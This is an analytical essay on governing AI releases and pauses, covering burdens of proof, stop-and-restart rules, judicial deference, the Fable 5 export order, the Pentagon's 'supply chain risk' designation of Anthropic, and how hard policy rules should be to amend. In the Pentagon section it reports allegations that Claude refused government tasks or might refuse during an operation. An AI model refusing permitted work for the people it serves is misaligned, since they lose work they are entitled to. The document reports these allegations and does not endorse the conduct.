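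The engineers' presentation was weak. The seals had also leaked on one warm-weather flight, which seemed to contradict the link with cold, and the engineers' data left out the flights with no damage. The presidential commission that investigated the accident included those flights. All four launches below 65°F had damaged seals, compared with three of the twenty warmer ones. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones is about 0.3%. That would easily have been enough to defeat a claim that the seals were safe at 36°F (2°C), the temperature at launch, though it doesn't prove that they would fail.

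The sociologist Diane Vaughan argued in a later book that the managers weren't knowingly gambling with lives. Over several years, NASA and Thiokol had come to accept a little more seal damage after each flight that returned safely. If she is right, honest people can shift the burden of proof without noticing, and a rule against bad motives won't prevent it.

NASA's most senior launch officials never heard about the dispute over launching Challenger. Thiokol sent a signed page recommending launch that left out its engineers' original advice against it. A practice like Anthropic's, of passing internal criticism to the board, would have helped, but only if the board had seen the criticism before the launch.

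An AI company can set the burden of proof through the wording of the question its panel votes on. The panel should vote on "the evidence shows that this model is safe enough to release", with doubt counting as a no, and should not let the chair replace this with "does anyone have proof that it's unsafe?" OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should have structured safety documentation before they continue any advanced reinforcement learning run. Such documentation keeps the burden on those who want to continue, provided they finish it before the meeting, unlike the managers at Thiokol, who wrote their reasons for launching Challenger during a break in theirs.

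### One to stop, a group to restart

Several industries let one person stop work that only others can restart. An AI company could let any of five officers, such as the heads of safety and security, halt a release or withdraw a model, and require a senior group to approve the restart. This fits the earlier cost formulas when the harm could be sudden, because an officer can act without waiting for a meeting.

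*Challenger* shows how such a rule can fail. Hardy promised not to launch over Thiokol's objection, which in practice gave the company a veto. Since NASA wouldn't overrule the objection, all the pressure went into getting Thiokol to withdraw it. A senior group at the company unanimously did so, and the launch formally complied with the rule. A chief executive who needs a second signature could put the same pressure on an Anthropic officer with a veto.

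Restarting the model should therefore require new evidence or a repair, not just a change of mind. The person who called the stop should attend the meeting on restarting and put any dissent in writing, and the board should receive that dissent before the model goes back into use. The officers also need protection from removal. EU banking law doesn't let a bank remove its head of risk without approval from the board in its supervisory role, and an AI company could adopt the same rule.

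The main drawback is needless stops. Suppose a company makes 50 updates a year, one of them dangerous, and each of the five officers independently has a 60% chance of stopping a dangerous update and a 5% chance of stopping a safe one. At least one officer would stop the dangerous update 99% of the time, but at least one would also stop 23% of the safe updates, so about eleven of the year's twelve stops would be false alarms. The speed of the restart matters more than the number of stops. If the group can clear each false alarm in a day, the company loses eleven days of availability a year, but if each takes three weeks, it loses 33 weeks.

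Mistaken stops also affect how officers behave. An officer whose last three stops were all mistaken and expensive will hesitate over the fourth. Suppose the officers become so wary that each stops only 1% of safe updates and 20% of dangerous ones. False alarms fall to 5%, which looks like an improvement, but the chance that anyone stops the dangerous update falls from 99% to 67%. An officer may also stay quiet, assuming that one of the other four will speak. A company that judges officers by how few mistaken stops they make will unintentionally discourage them from stopping dangerous updates.

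Toyota's factories separate the alarm from the stop. A worker who sees a fault pulls a cord to call a team leader, and the line halts only if they can't solve the problem before the car reaches the end of that work area. Workers pull the cord often because it causes little disruption and nobody treats it as an accusation. A new model release could work similarly. Any employee could trigger a hold of a few hours, one officer could extend it to three days, and only the senior group could extend it further. If the group failed to meet, the model would stay unreleased, because otherwise managers could end a hold by being too busy to meet.

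A hold on a model already in use may have to take effect immediately, so the company should keep an older version ready, as OpenAI had in April 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic both let any employee report a suspected breach of their frameworks, and Anthropic accepts anonymous reports and promises protection from retaliation. But neither framework lets the employee hold a release during the investigation.

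## How far a court or appeal body should defer

An AI company's internal rules settle a dispute only until someone takes it to a court or an outside appeal panel. The reviewers must then decide how much weight to give the original decision-maker's judgment, which lawyers call deference. Reviewers who defer heavily uphold most decisions, whether to release a model or to stop one.

### Four standards and one suspended model

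American courts mostly use four standards of review. From least to most deferential, they are:

- Fresh decision: the judge answers the question as if nobody had answered it before. Most questions of law get this treatment.
- Clear error: the judge overturns a finding only with a firm conviction that it is mistaken. Appeal courts apply this to facts that a trial judge has found.
- Substantial evidence: a finding stands if a reasonable person could have reached it from the evidence. This is usual after an agency has held a formal hearing.
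- Arbitrary and capricious: a decision stands unless the agency overlooked an important part of the problem, contradicted its own evidence or gave an implausible explanation. Most other agency decisions get this review.

Suppose a law lets an agency suspend any AI model that would probably give attackers serious new help. The agency suspends a model, and the developer goes to court. Here is what would happen to the suspension in four versions of the case:

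| What the agency had | Fresh decision | Clear error | Substantial evidence | Arbitrary and capricious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly balanced tests; the judge leans slightly towards the developer | Overturned | Stands | Stands | Stands |
| One alarming test and two larger reassuring ones; the judge is sure the agency is wrong, but a reasonable person could disagree | Overturned | Overturned | Stands | Stands |
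| A rival company's phone call and no tests | Overturned | Overturned | Overturned | Overturned |
| Strong evidence, but the agency ignored the developer's offer to switch off only the coding tool | Stands | Stands | Stands | Sent back |

When the evidence for a suspension is strong, the developer's best chance of overturning it is under arbitrary-and-capricious review, the standard that is supposed to favour the agency most. This standard is lenient about the agency's conclusions but fairly strict about how the agency reached them. If the agency never explained why switching off the coding tool would not be enough, the judge may not supply that reason, and the agency has to reconsider. A judge deciding afresh could conclude that switching off the tool would not be enough and keep the suspension.

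The table makes the standards look more distinct than they are. In 1999 the Supreme Court said it could not find a single case in which a court had admitted that using clear error instead of substantial evidence, or the reverse, would have changed the result. Courts often treat the last two standards as the same test when the dispute is about facts. A case usually involves several standards, one for each question.

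How much a reviewer should defer depends on who is more likely to be right. Suppose the agency decides correctly 80% of the time and a judge would do so only 70% of the time. Letting the judge decide every case afresh would make decisions worse. But suppose the judge is firmly convinced in a fifth of cases, and is right in 95% of those. If the judge overturns the agency only in those cases, and the two make independent mistakes, the final decision is right 83% of the time (0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.8), which is better than either alone.

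If political pressure reduces the agency's accuracy to 60%, the same rule gives 67%, and the judge should decide afresh. An appeal panel for AI decisions therefore needs to know how often the original decision-maker is wrong. A developer or agency that keeps no record of this has a weak claim to deference.

### When an agency changes course

The US Supreme Court established in *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983) that an agency must give reasons for reversing a safety rule, just as it must for making one. The transportation department had ordered carmakers to fit airbags or automatic seat belts, but cancelled the order in 1981, before it took effect. The department said it could no longer be confident of the safety benefits because carmakers planned to use belts that people could easily detach. The justices unanimously held that the cancellation was arbitrary because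 the department had not considered the obvious alternative of requiring airbags.

The Court rejected the carmakers' trade association's argument that cancelling a rule should get the very light review that courts give to a decision not to regulate at all. It also held that an agency that cites "substantial uncertainty" has to explain why the uncertainty supports its choice. For AI, this would prevent a regulator from lifting a pause merely because the tests were inconclusive.

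However, an agency that changes its policy does not have to convince a court that the new policy is better. In *FCC v. Fox* (2009), the broadcasting regulator had begun to punish isolated swear words that it used to tolerate. A 5–4 majority held that an agency must acknowledge the change, have good reasons for the new policy and believe that it is better. The agency must explain itself more fully only if the new policy contradicts its earlier findings of fact or if people have relied heavily on the old policy. An AI regulator could therefore suspend a model in June that it had found safe in March, but it would have to explain what was wrong with the March finding.

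In *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents* (2020), the US Supreme Court blocked the government from ending a programme that let about 700,000 people who had come to the United States as children live and work there. The 5–4 majority ruled this way partly because the department had not considered how those people had relied on the programme in planning their lives. The department could have decided that ending the programme was worth the disruption, but it had to address that disruption. The Court also disregarded most of the better explanation that a new secretary wrote nine months later. Under this rule, an official who suspended an AI model without giving reasons could not repair the order by explaining it afterwards on social media.

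In *FDA v. Wages and White Lion* (2025), companies that wanted to sell flavoured e-cigarette liquids complained that the FDA, the US drug regulator, had changed its demands after they applied. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected most of this complaint because the FDA's guidance had never said exactly which studies it would require. The Court left open whether it mattered that the FDA hadn't read the companies' marketing plans, even though the agency had called those plans critical. The ruling is reasonable, but it gives regulators a reason to keep their guidance vague, because companies can't accuse an agency of abandoning a test it never committed to. If legislators want predictable conditions for restarting an AI model, they will have to require the agency to publish them.

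An agency can't avoid giving reasons by asking a court to cancel a rule for it. *Appeals court rejects Trump EPA bid to abandon rule* (Daly, 2026) reports that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) asked judges to invalidate its own 2024 limits on soot. The judges unanimously refused in June 2026, leaving the limits in force for now.

The courts in these cases treated making and undoing a rule alike, but review still favours products already on sale. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), death row prisoners asked the courts to make the FDA act against the use of certain drugs in executions. The Supreme Court held that judges generally may not review an agency's refusal to enforce the law. An AI agency can therefore expect to defend itself in court if it suspends a safe model, but it usually can't be sued for leaving a dangerous one in use.

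### Predictions and definitions

In *Baltimore Gas v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1983), decided less than three weeks before *State Farm*, the Court said that judges should be at their most deferential when an agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science. The nuclear regulator had told its licensing boards to assume that buried radioactive waste would never leak, and the Court accepted that assumption.

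A regulator predicting what an AI model might enable could ask for the same deference the nuclear regulator received in *Baltimore Gas*. But deference in that case helped the product go ahead, because the regulator's assumption made nuclear plants easier to license. The nuclear regulator had also set out the uncertainties in public. An agency that keeps its tests secret has not earned the same trust, because judges could not tell whether it had made a prediction or a guess.

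Courts give no such deference on what a statute means. In *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court ended a forty-year-old practice of accepting an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law, although Congress can still expressly leave a choice to an agency. An AI suspension would usually raise both kinds of issue, so judges would defer to the agency on how dangerous the model is but decide for themselves whether the law covers AI models.

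### Asbestos

The EPA banned most asbestos products in July 1989, after ten years of work. It estimated that the ban would save 148 to 202 lives over thirteen years and cost $450 million to $800 million. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, struck down most of the ban in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991).

The standard of proof, substantial evidence, was lenient, but it gave the EPA little help because the agency had so much to prove. The law required it to choose the "least burdensome" way of reducing the risk. The judges read this as a duty to work out the costs and benefits of milder measures before choosing a ban, and the EPA had mainly compared a ban with doing nothing.

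Some of the criticism was fair. The EPA had not properly examined whether brakes without asbestos would cause more road deaths, and for one product it was willing to impose costs of $23.7 million to save less than a third of a life. The judges could have sent the ban back with those faults listed and left it in force for two years while the EPA corrected them. Instead the products stayed legal, and the agency largely gave up trying to ban existing chemicals under that law.

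Congress removed the "least burdensome" requirement in 2016. In March 2024, more than 32 years after the court's decision, the EPA banned the remaining uses of chrysotile, the only kind of asbestos that American companies still imported. Asbestos use had already fallen a great deal, mainly because sick workers sued, so the lack of a ban did less damage than it might have. Lawsuits wouldn't provide this protection against a hazard whose victims can't trace their injuries to one product, as with many AI misuses.

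The new ban also went to the Fifth Circuit. Chemical companies argued that it went too far, while unions and public health groups argued that it did not go far enough. In 2025 the EPA told the court that it would reconsider the ban, but changed its mind within weeks. On 19 November 2026 the judges dismissed every challenge because no challenger had shown standing, meaning a concrete injury that the court could remedy (Engelhardt (2026), in *Texas Chemistry Council v. United States Environmental Protection Agency*). Gelman (2026), in *No Standing, Asbestos Ban Stands*, notes that this is the first asbestos ban under the law to survive an appeal. But the court did not consider whether the EPA had enough evidence, so the ruling doesn't show that review has become more lenient.

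Another case suggests that it hasn't. In September 2026 the Fifth Circuit struck down the EPA's restrictions on methylene chloride, a toxic solvent. The restrictions had banned 40 of its 53 recognised uses and allowed the rest under strict controls (Jones, 2026, *Methylene Chloride Ruling Limits EPA Rule*). The court also threw out the finding that the solvent posed an unreasonable risk (Bergeson, 2026, *Appellate Court Grants Industry Petitioners’ Petition for Review*), so the EPA can't base milder restrictions on that finding.

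In 1991, a US appeals court overturned most of the EPA's asbestos ban, partly because the agency had not adequately evaluated less burdensome alternatives. If an AI law similarly lets a regulator suspend a model only after costing every milder alternative, a dangerous model could stay in use for as long as the analysis takes. The regulator should have to consider only the alternatives that the developer proposes, which is a much shorter list.

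### Was the Fable 5 order lawful?

Lutnick's order against Claude Fable 5 relied on export-control law. He cited the rule on military intelligence users and a power to set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security, as Mayer Brown explain. Both grounds require an export, so the order was lawful only if answering a foreigner's prompt counts as one.

Under the export regulations, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. But someone who uses Fable 5 sends a question over the internet and gets an answer without seeing the model's weights or source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that Commerce itself said in 2016 that potential access to technology alone is not a release. The rule also excludes object code, the machine-readable form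 of a program, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

The Commerce Department told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely was not an export. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to bring remote access under export control, which suggests its members thought existing law did not cover it.

The government has two plausible replies. The first is that a rival laboratory can train its own model on many of Fable 5's answers (distillation) and so extract some of the technology without access to the weights. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, adds that some answers might themselves be controlled technology, for instance if they contain information needed to build cyberattack software. That could justify blocking dangerous answers, but a ban on all foreign use would make sense only if Anthropic's filters didn't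 work. He thinks the weights are the clearest case for export control. A control on weights would affect Anthropic's foreign engineers, but not its customers.

The order's breadth is another weakness. The military intelligence rule concerns users in particular countries, but the order covered a Canadian lawyer as well as a Russian intelligence officer. If a judge decided these issues without deferring to Commerce, the department would probably fail to justify covering ordinary customers, but would have a better chance of justifying covering employees who handle the weights.

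But a judge might never decide them afresh. Section 4821 of title 50 of the US Code exempts actions under the export-control law from the ordinary rules on public consultation and judicial review, so challengers can't seek arbitrary-and-capricious review, which requires an agency to give reasons. They can still bring constitutional claims or argue that an official acted entirely outside the powers Congress granted. In 2025 the Supreme Court compared the second kind of claim to a "Hail Mary pass", a desperate attempt that rarely succeeds. A court might therefore leave Commerce's reading of "export" in place even if it were wrong, as long as it wasn't obviously wrong.

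Legion LegalTech, a Californian firm that makes software for lawyers, sued on 23 June. Its developers include Canadians working in Canada, who lost access to the model their product depended on. Legion asked the court to cancel the order and called the harm to its business "immediate, irreparable, and existential" (The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown*, 2026). It argued that the order went beyond what the export-control law and the statute on emergency economic powers allow, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). Anthropic, which was negotiating with Commerce at the time, did not join the suit. It may have judged that a lawsuit would slow the model's return.

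Lutnick lifted the controls a week later, well before the government's deadline for answering the complaint. This creates a further obstacle, because courts generally don't rule on orders that are no longer in force. In the D.C. Circuit's *United States Ordnance, Inc. v. Department of State* (2007), an arms maker challenged a policy of denying it export licences. The State Department dropped the policy during the appeal, so the judges dismissed the case and vacated the lower court's judgment. Legion could reply that Lutnick has reserved the right to reimpose the controls, and that courts sometimes still hear a case when an official could easily repeat the challenged action. Otherwise, an agency could suspend a model for a few weeks, lift the order when somebody sues and never have to defend it.

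### Two courts on one "supply chain risk"

Anthropic did go to court over an earlier dispute, with the Pentagon. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic refused to allow its use for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. On 27 February 2026 President Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" under two statutes, whose disputes go to different courts. He alleged that Claude might fail or refuse during a military operation, not that it would help attackers.

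Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic in August in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026). Four weeks later, the D.C. Circuit considered much the same events in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) and upheld the other designation by two votes to one.

| Issue | California | Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Whose sabotage the statute covers | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
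| Claude's past refusals | A health agency was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic fixed the problem promptly | Claude had refused government tasks more than once |
| Could Anthropic interfere? | Not with a model the Pentagon had already installed | It might manipulate the model's design |
| Notice | Anthropic should have had a chance to respond beforehand | Prompt notice and a chance to respond afterwards were enough |
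| Result | Unlawful | Lawful |

The wording of the two statutes explains part of the difference, since an American company fits the term "any person" more easily than "an adversary". Deference explains more of it. The Washington majority said that national security assessments call for "more deference", as quoted in CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an article from a trade group that backed Anthropic in court. The Pentagon asked Lin for the deference that scientific predictions received in *Baltimore Gas*. She answered that the designation would fail "even according maximum deference", because the file contained no reason to expect sabotage.

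The government's whole rationale was a four-page memo that an official wrote one business day after Hegseth announced the result. In a declaration of 17 March, the Pentagon warned that Anthropic might switch Claude off during an operation, but in a second declaration a week later it discussed only the risk from updates. Hegseth also stated that no less intrusive measure was available, but he did not show that anyone had looked for one. The day after the designation became final, the official who wrote the memo told Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a new contract. On this evidence, Lin seems right that the reasons came after the decision. If courts accept reasons like these whenever an official mentions national security, the requirement to give reasons will do very little to constrain officials.

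The government's supporters say that Lin undervalued the Pentagon's uncertainty about a supplier that wanted to control lawful military uses (Thayer, 2026, *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*). Thayer filed a brief for the government's side in Washington. Such uncertainty is a good reason for the Pentagon to buy from another supplier, which Lin's ruling allows, but a weaker reason for the designation, which also stops defence contractors from using Claude in their Pentagon work.

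The dissenting judge in Washington, Karen Henderson, thought Congress had aimed the statute at deliberate, deceptive subversion. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, also criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. The case was still open in November.

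Until then the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems, even though it lost in California. A decision that rests on two separate legal grounds is harder to overturn because the challenger has to defeat both. An AI appeal rule could reduce the government's advantage by requiring one panel to hear all challenges to the same decision.

### Who waits during the appeal

Reviews take months, so somebody has to decide whether the original decision applies in the meantime. A stay is a court order that suspends the decision during the case, and a preliminary injunction can have a similar effect. Under *Nken v. Holder* (2009), judges consider four things before granting a stay: how likely the challenger is to win, whether the challenger would suffer irreparable harm without it, whether it would harm others, and the public interest.

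Anthropic also got opposite rulings on whether to delay a court order. In March Lin blocked the designation in her case but delayed her order for seven days to let the government appeal, as DW reported. The government appealed on the seventh day (Bloomberg's *DOJ to Appeal Court Order Halting Trump's Ban on Anthropic AI*, 2026). In her final ruling in August, Lin refused another seven-day delay because the government had obeyed the first order for five months without identifying any harm.

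In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit refused a stay on 8 April without deciding who was likely to win. The judges accepted that Anthropic would probably lose money it could never recover, but they thought this "relatively contained risk of financial harm" mattered less than avoiding interference with the Pentagon's choice of AI supplier during a war. They agreed to hear the case quickly, but 206 days still passed between the designation and the ruling.

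Anthropic had asked for the stay on 11 March, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, and the court took four weeks to rule on the request. Claude Fable 5 was offline for eighteen days. If Anthropic had challenged that suspension and the court had moved at the same speed, the model would have been back before the judges ruled on a stay. After 206 days, a company may have replaced the model and would gain little from winning the appeal, so for most AI suspensions the decision on a stay will in practice be the final one.

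When a court decides whether a model should be online during an appeal, the severity of the possible harm should count for more than who is likely to win. The model in the earlier example does 99 times as much harm if it is dangerous as it does good if it is safe. If the appeal lasts a tenth of the period and there is a 5% chance that the model is dangerous, leaving it online has an expected loss of about 0.50, compared with about 0.10 for keeping it offline. These figures ignore switching costs and assume that harm builds up evenly. The model should therefore stay offline even though it is 95% likely to be safe. If the possible harm only equalled the benefit, it should go back online.

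A developer can also have a strong legal case even when its model is dangerous. The developer may be certain to win because the agency forgot to consider switching off the coding tool, even though every test shows that the model can write attack code. If the judge looks only at who is likely to win, the dangerous model goes back into use because of a procedural mistake. It would be better to give the agency a short deadline to correct the mistake and keep the model offline until then.

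An AI appeal rule could combine these points by reducing deference over time. An emergency suspension would stay in force during the appeal, but the panel would have to rule within fourteen days. In that first ruling, it would ask only whether the agency had real evidence and had considered the narrower measures that the developer proposed. If the suspension lasted sixty days, the panel would decide for itself whether the model was safe enough, with the developer bearing the burden of proof. By then testers would have had time to examine the model, so there would be less reason to rely on the agency's first impression.

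The panel might also restore a model while the agency appeals to a higher court. A delay of a few days, like Lin's in March, would give the agency time to ask that court to keep the model offline. The developer should have to keep the weights private until the appeal is over, because weights can't be recalled once they are released.

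## How hard it should be to change the rule itself

A quota, a deadline or a burden of proof works only as long as nobody changes the rule that sets it. Suppose a company's safety panel needs seven votes out of nine to lift a pause, but any five members can rewrite the panel's charter. Five members who want to end a pause can lower the quota to five, then lift the pause themselves. On the panel from the earlier voting examples, this could raise the chance of lifting a justified pause from 0.4% to 9.9%.

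Hungary's governing party did something similar in 2010. A clause from 1995 required four fifths of parliament to agree on the procedure for drafting a new constitution. But two thirds could amend the existing constitution, including that clause, and the party had slightly more than two thirds of the seats. It repealed the clause, then passed a new constitution the next year without opposition support.

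Rewriting a rule usually has drawbacks for panel members, because it attracts more attention than a single decision and also affects later cases. A member who wants this pause to end may still want the higher quota for the next one. If the rule is easy to amend, members' reluctance to change it is its only protection.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

In September 2023, Anthropic committed in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy to "pause the scaling" of its models, or delay their release, whenever its safety procedures could not keep up. Anthropic called this promise "perhaps the most notable aspect" of the policy in *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's proposals on the subject. The company removed the promise in February 2026.

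| Version | When Anthropic would pause or delay | Exception |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Whenever its safety procedures fell behind its models | An "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival about to cause a catastrophe |
| May 2025 | "We will pause training until" the required security is in place | Anthropic might lower its requirements if a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards |
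| February 2026 | If it has a clear lead, or if all its close rivals have strong safety measures and it needs time to match them | None, because the promise is already conditional |

Anthropic had therefore widened the exception before it dropped the promise. According to GovAI, Anthropic used to start from strict safeguards and could relax them if rivals didn't follow. Since the 2026 rewrite, it starts from weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if rivals strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead. It still publishes the stricter measures as recommendations for the industry, but now writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

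Under the May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, ending a pause in training could require months of engineering to protect the model's weights from theft. Changing the policy itself required only that the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose the change and that the board approve it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which had no veto of its own. Anthropic set no standard of evidence or waiting period for changes. Amodei and the board approved the rewrite unanimously, according to a *TIME* report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*.

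The rewrite also slightly loosened the rule on notice. Anthropic previously had to publish a new version before it took effect, but can now publish it on the day it takes effect.

### Why Anthropic changed it

Anthropic gave three main reasons for the change: its danger thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous, the political climate had turned against regulation, and no company could meet the strictest requirements alone. Its models passed most of the quick tests on biological weapons, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but those tests didn't show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial also left the question open, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

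Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, explains in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that the old policy would have forced Anthropic to stop or slow down, perhaps for years, if it had declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds. Because of this, he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models had not crossed them. He doesn't think the company made unreasonable judgements, but a severe automatic penalty can bias the evidence used to decide whether it applies.

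The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz gives the critics' reply in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), arguing that people relied on the promise and that breaking it makes future promises by any AI company less believable. He quotes Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, as saying that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Karnofsky replies that Anthropic could always revise the policy, though he accepts that the company is responsible for giving the impression of a firmer commitment.

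The two sides disagree less than this suggests. Mowshowitz writes that almost nobody wants Anthropic to carry out a senseless pause just because it once promised to. Habryka calls the old policy unworkable but wants the company held to account for making the promise. Mowshowitz and GovAI would both rather the company change its promise openly than quietly break it later.

Anthropic learned from experience that its thresholds were ambiguous, which is a good reason to revise them. Competition is a weaker reason, because the company knew in 2023 that rivals might not pause, and its promise mattered mainly because of that possibility. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead." A commitment that lapses when competitors move ahead offers little protection against competitive pressure. A better amendment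 rule would require the company to identify what it has learned since writing the original.

The timing of a change matters too. Karnofsky says that waiting until the last moment would have taught other companies that they could drop a commitment as soon as it became inconvenient. Anthropic came closer to a last-minute change with a smaller revision in May 2025. That month it first applied its ASL-3 safeguards, which it requires for models that might help novices build weapons, and it narrowed the security part of that standard so that the safeguards no longer had to protect against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic explained that few employees could steal a model and that the main danger was many outsiders using an unguarded one. That may be correct, but people outside the company have less reason to trust a correction made just as the rule begins to apply.

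Anthropic has since paused the general release of new advanced models anyway. Amodei wrote on 30 November 2026 that the pause was meant to let safety and security measures keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Mowshowitz had promised to admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for a long time at significant cost, and this may turn out to be such a pause. It shows that a company can stop without a rule requiring it to. But the July version of the policy contains no test for ending this kind of pause, so Anthropic's leaders can end it whenever they choose.

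### How constitutions protect themselves

The US Constitution is hard to amend. Two thirds of each house of Congress can propose an amendment, and three quarters of the states, now 38 of 50, must ratify it. Two thirds of the state legislatures can also require Congress to call a convention to propose amendments, but they never have. Congress has sent 33 amendments to the states since 1789, and the states have ratified 27. Any thirteen states can block an amendment, and the thirteen least populous have less than 5% of the population.

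Other countries rely more on delay. Sweden has traditionally required two votes by simple majority with a general election between them, so voters can remove the politicians who supported a change before it becomes final. In Finland, an amendment normally needs a simple majority before an election and two thirds after it, but parliament can skip the wait if five sixths agree that the matter is urgent. An AI company could copy this by requiring a long delay for most changes but letting a near-unanimous board act immediately.

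To amend its constitution, Denmark requires approval by two parliaments with an election between them, followed by a referendum. A majority of those voting must support the amendment, and these supporters must make up at least 40% of the electorate. The threshold was once 45%, and in 1939 an amendment won about 92% of the votes cast but failed because its supporters were only 44.5% of the electorate. For meeting the threshold, not voting has the same effect as voting no. Similarly, if a company's charter requires five votes from a panel of nine and only five members attend, each of them has a veto.

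Some constitutions forbid certain amendments. Germany's bars amendments that abandon human dignity or democracy. Honduras had an unamendable ban on re-electing its president, but in 2015 its Supreme Court declared the ban inapplicable, and the president won a second term two years later. Unamendable clauses can also make a mistake permanent. In 1861 the US Congress proposed an amendment that would have permanently barred Congress from abolishing slavery in the states. A few states ratified it. If enough had, the Thirteenth Amendment, which abolished slavery four years later, would have been unconstitutional on its face.

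A company has even less power to bind itself permanently, because a board that writes an unamendable policy can usually replace the whole policy. The company can make a stronger promise only by giving an outsider the power to enforce it, for example through a contract or a law.

### Prohibition under equal thresholds

The United States banned alcoholic drinks and then reversed the ban under the same voting thresholds. Congress proposed the Eighteenth Amendment in December 1917, and the required 36th state ratified it in January 1919. In 1930 Morris Sheppard, the senator who had introduced the amendment, said repeal was as likely as a hummingbird flying to Mars with the Washington Monument tied to its tail. Congress proposed repeal in February 1933, and the 36th state ratified it that December.

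A supermajority rule can therefore allow a quick reversal if opinion changes enough, and the states ratified repeal faster than they had ratified Prohibition. But opinion had to change a great deal. Thirteen of the 48 states could have blocked Prohibition in 1919, and the same number could have blocked its repeal in 1933 even if all the others wanted it gone. Prohibition was therefore still law in 1930, when it no longer had enough support to pass.

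The ban and its repeal needed ratification by the same share of states. State legislatures ratified the ban, but Congress sent its repeal to specially elected state conventions, partly because supporters of the ban had a lot of influence in the legislatures. The repeal is still the only amendment that states have ratified by convention.

Congress had also weakened the ban months before repeal without amending the Constitution, which banned "intoxicating" drinks but left Congress to define them by ordinary law. In March 1933 a simple majority in Congress raised the limit for beer from 0.5% alcohol to 3.2%, and beer was on sale again in April. An AI company that makes it hard to drop a ban on releasing "high-risk" models should make it just as hard to change which models count as high-risk.

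### Does the difficulty of amendment matter?

In a classic 1994 article, *Toward a Theory of Constitutional Amendment*, the political scientist Donald Lutz compared the constitutions of the American states and of 32 countries. He scored how hard each country's constitution was to amend by adding up the hurdles, such as supermajorities, second votes and referendums, and compared the scores with the number of amendments a year. The United States scored highest, at 5.10, and New Zealand lowest, at 0.50. Countries amended their constitutions less often when the procedure was harder and more often when the constitution was longer.

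Ginsburg and Melton (2015), in *Does the Constitutional Amendment Rule Matter at All?*, found that "amendment culture", meaning shared attitudes about whether amendment is desirable, predicts change better than the rule does. They had no direct measure of attitudes, so they used how often a country had amended its previous constitution. Japan and Germany show why culture is a plausible explanation. Both require two thirds of both houses of parliament, and Japan also requires a referendum. Germany has amended its 1949 constitution more than 60 times, while Japan did not amend its 1947 constitution in the first 75 years. The referendum requirement seems unlikely to explain all of that difference.

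The measure has a serious weakness. Countries often keep the same amendment rule when they replace a constitution, so a low amendment rate under the old one could reflect a strict rule as much as a reluctant public. *The World's Most Difficult Constitution to Amend?* notes that on this measure American amendment culture is "fossilized", because nobody ever amended the country's first constitution, the Articles of Confederation. But amending the Articles required the agreement of all thirteen states, and single states had blocked proposals that the others accepted, so the lack of amendments was at least partly due to the rule.

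The Articles of Confederation also show the danger of making amendment too hard. The 1787 Constitution, which replaced them, dropped the unanimity rule and provided that it would take effect once nine states ratified it. A company that cannot amend an unworkable safety policy may similarly abandon the whole policy, including the parts that work.

Later studies have not settled the question. Tarabar and Young (2019), in *What Constitutes a Constitutional Amendment Culture?*, used surveys of national values as a more direct measure of culture, covering up to 128 constitutional periods in 54 countries. They found more amendments in individualistic and long-term-oriented societies and fewer in societies that dislike uncertainty. They also note that measures of amendment difficulty often don't correlate with amendment rates, or correlate in the wrong direction. *Social Capital Institutional Rules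 and Constitutional Amendment Rates*, however, finds that stricter rules do reduce amendments, both in democracies worldwide and the American states, but that active citizens and trust in politics can offset the effect.

According to *Measuring Amendment Difficulty*, no existing ranking of amendment difficulty is reliable, because they all omit unwritten sources of difficulty. Amendment rates also count a spelling correction the same as the abolition of a monarchy. The safest reading is that a strict rule makes change harder for people who want it, but an easy rule doesn't give anyone a reason to seek it.

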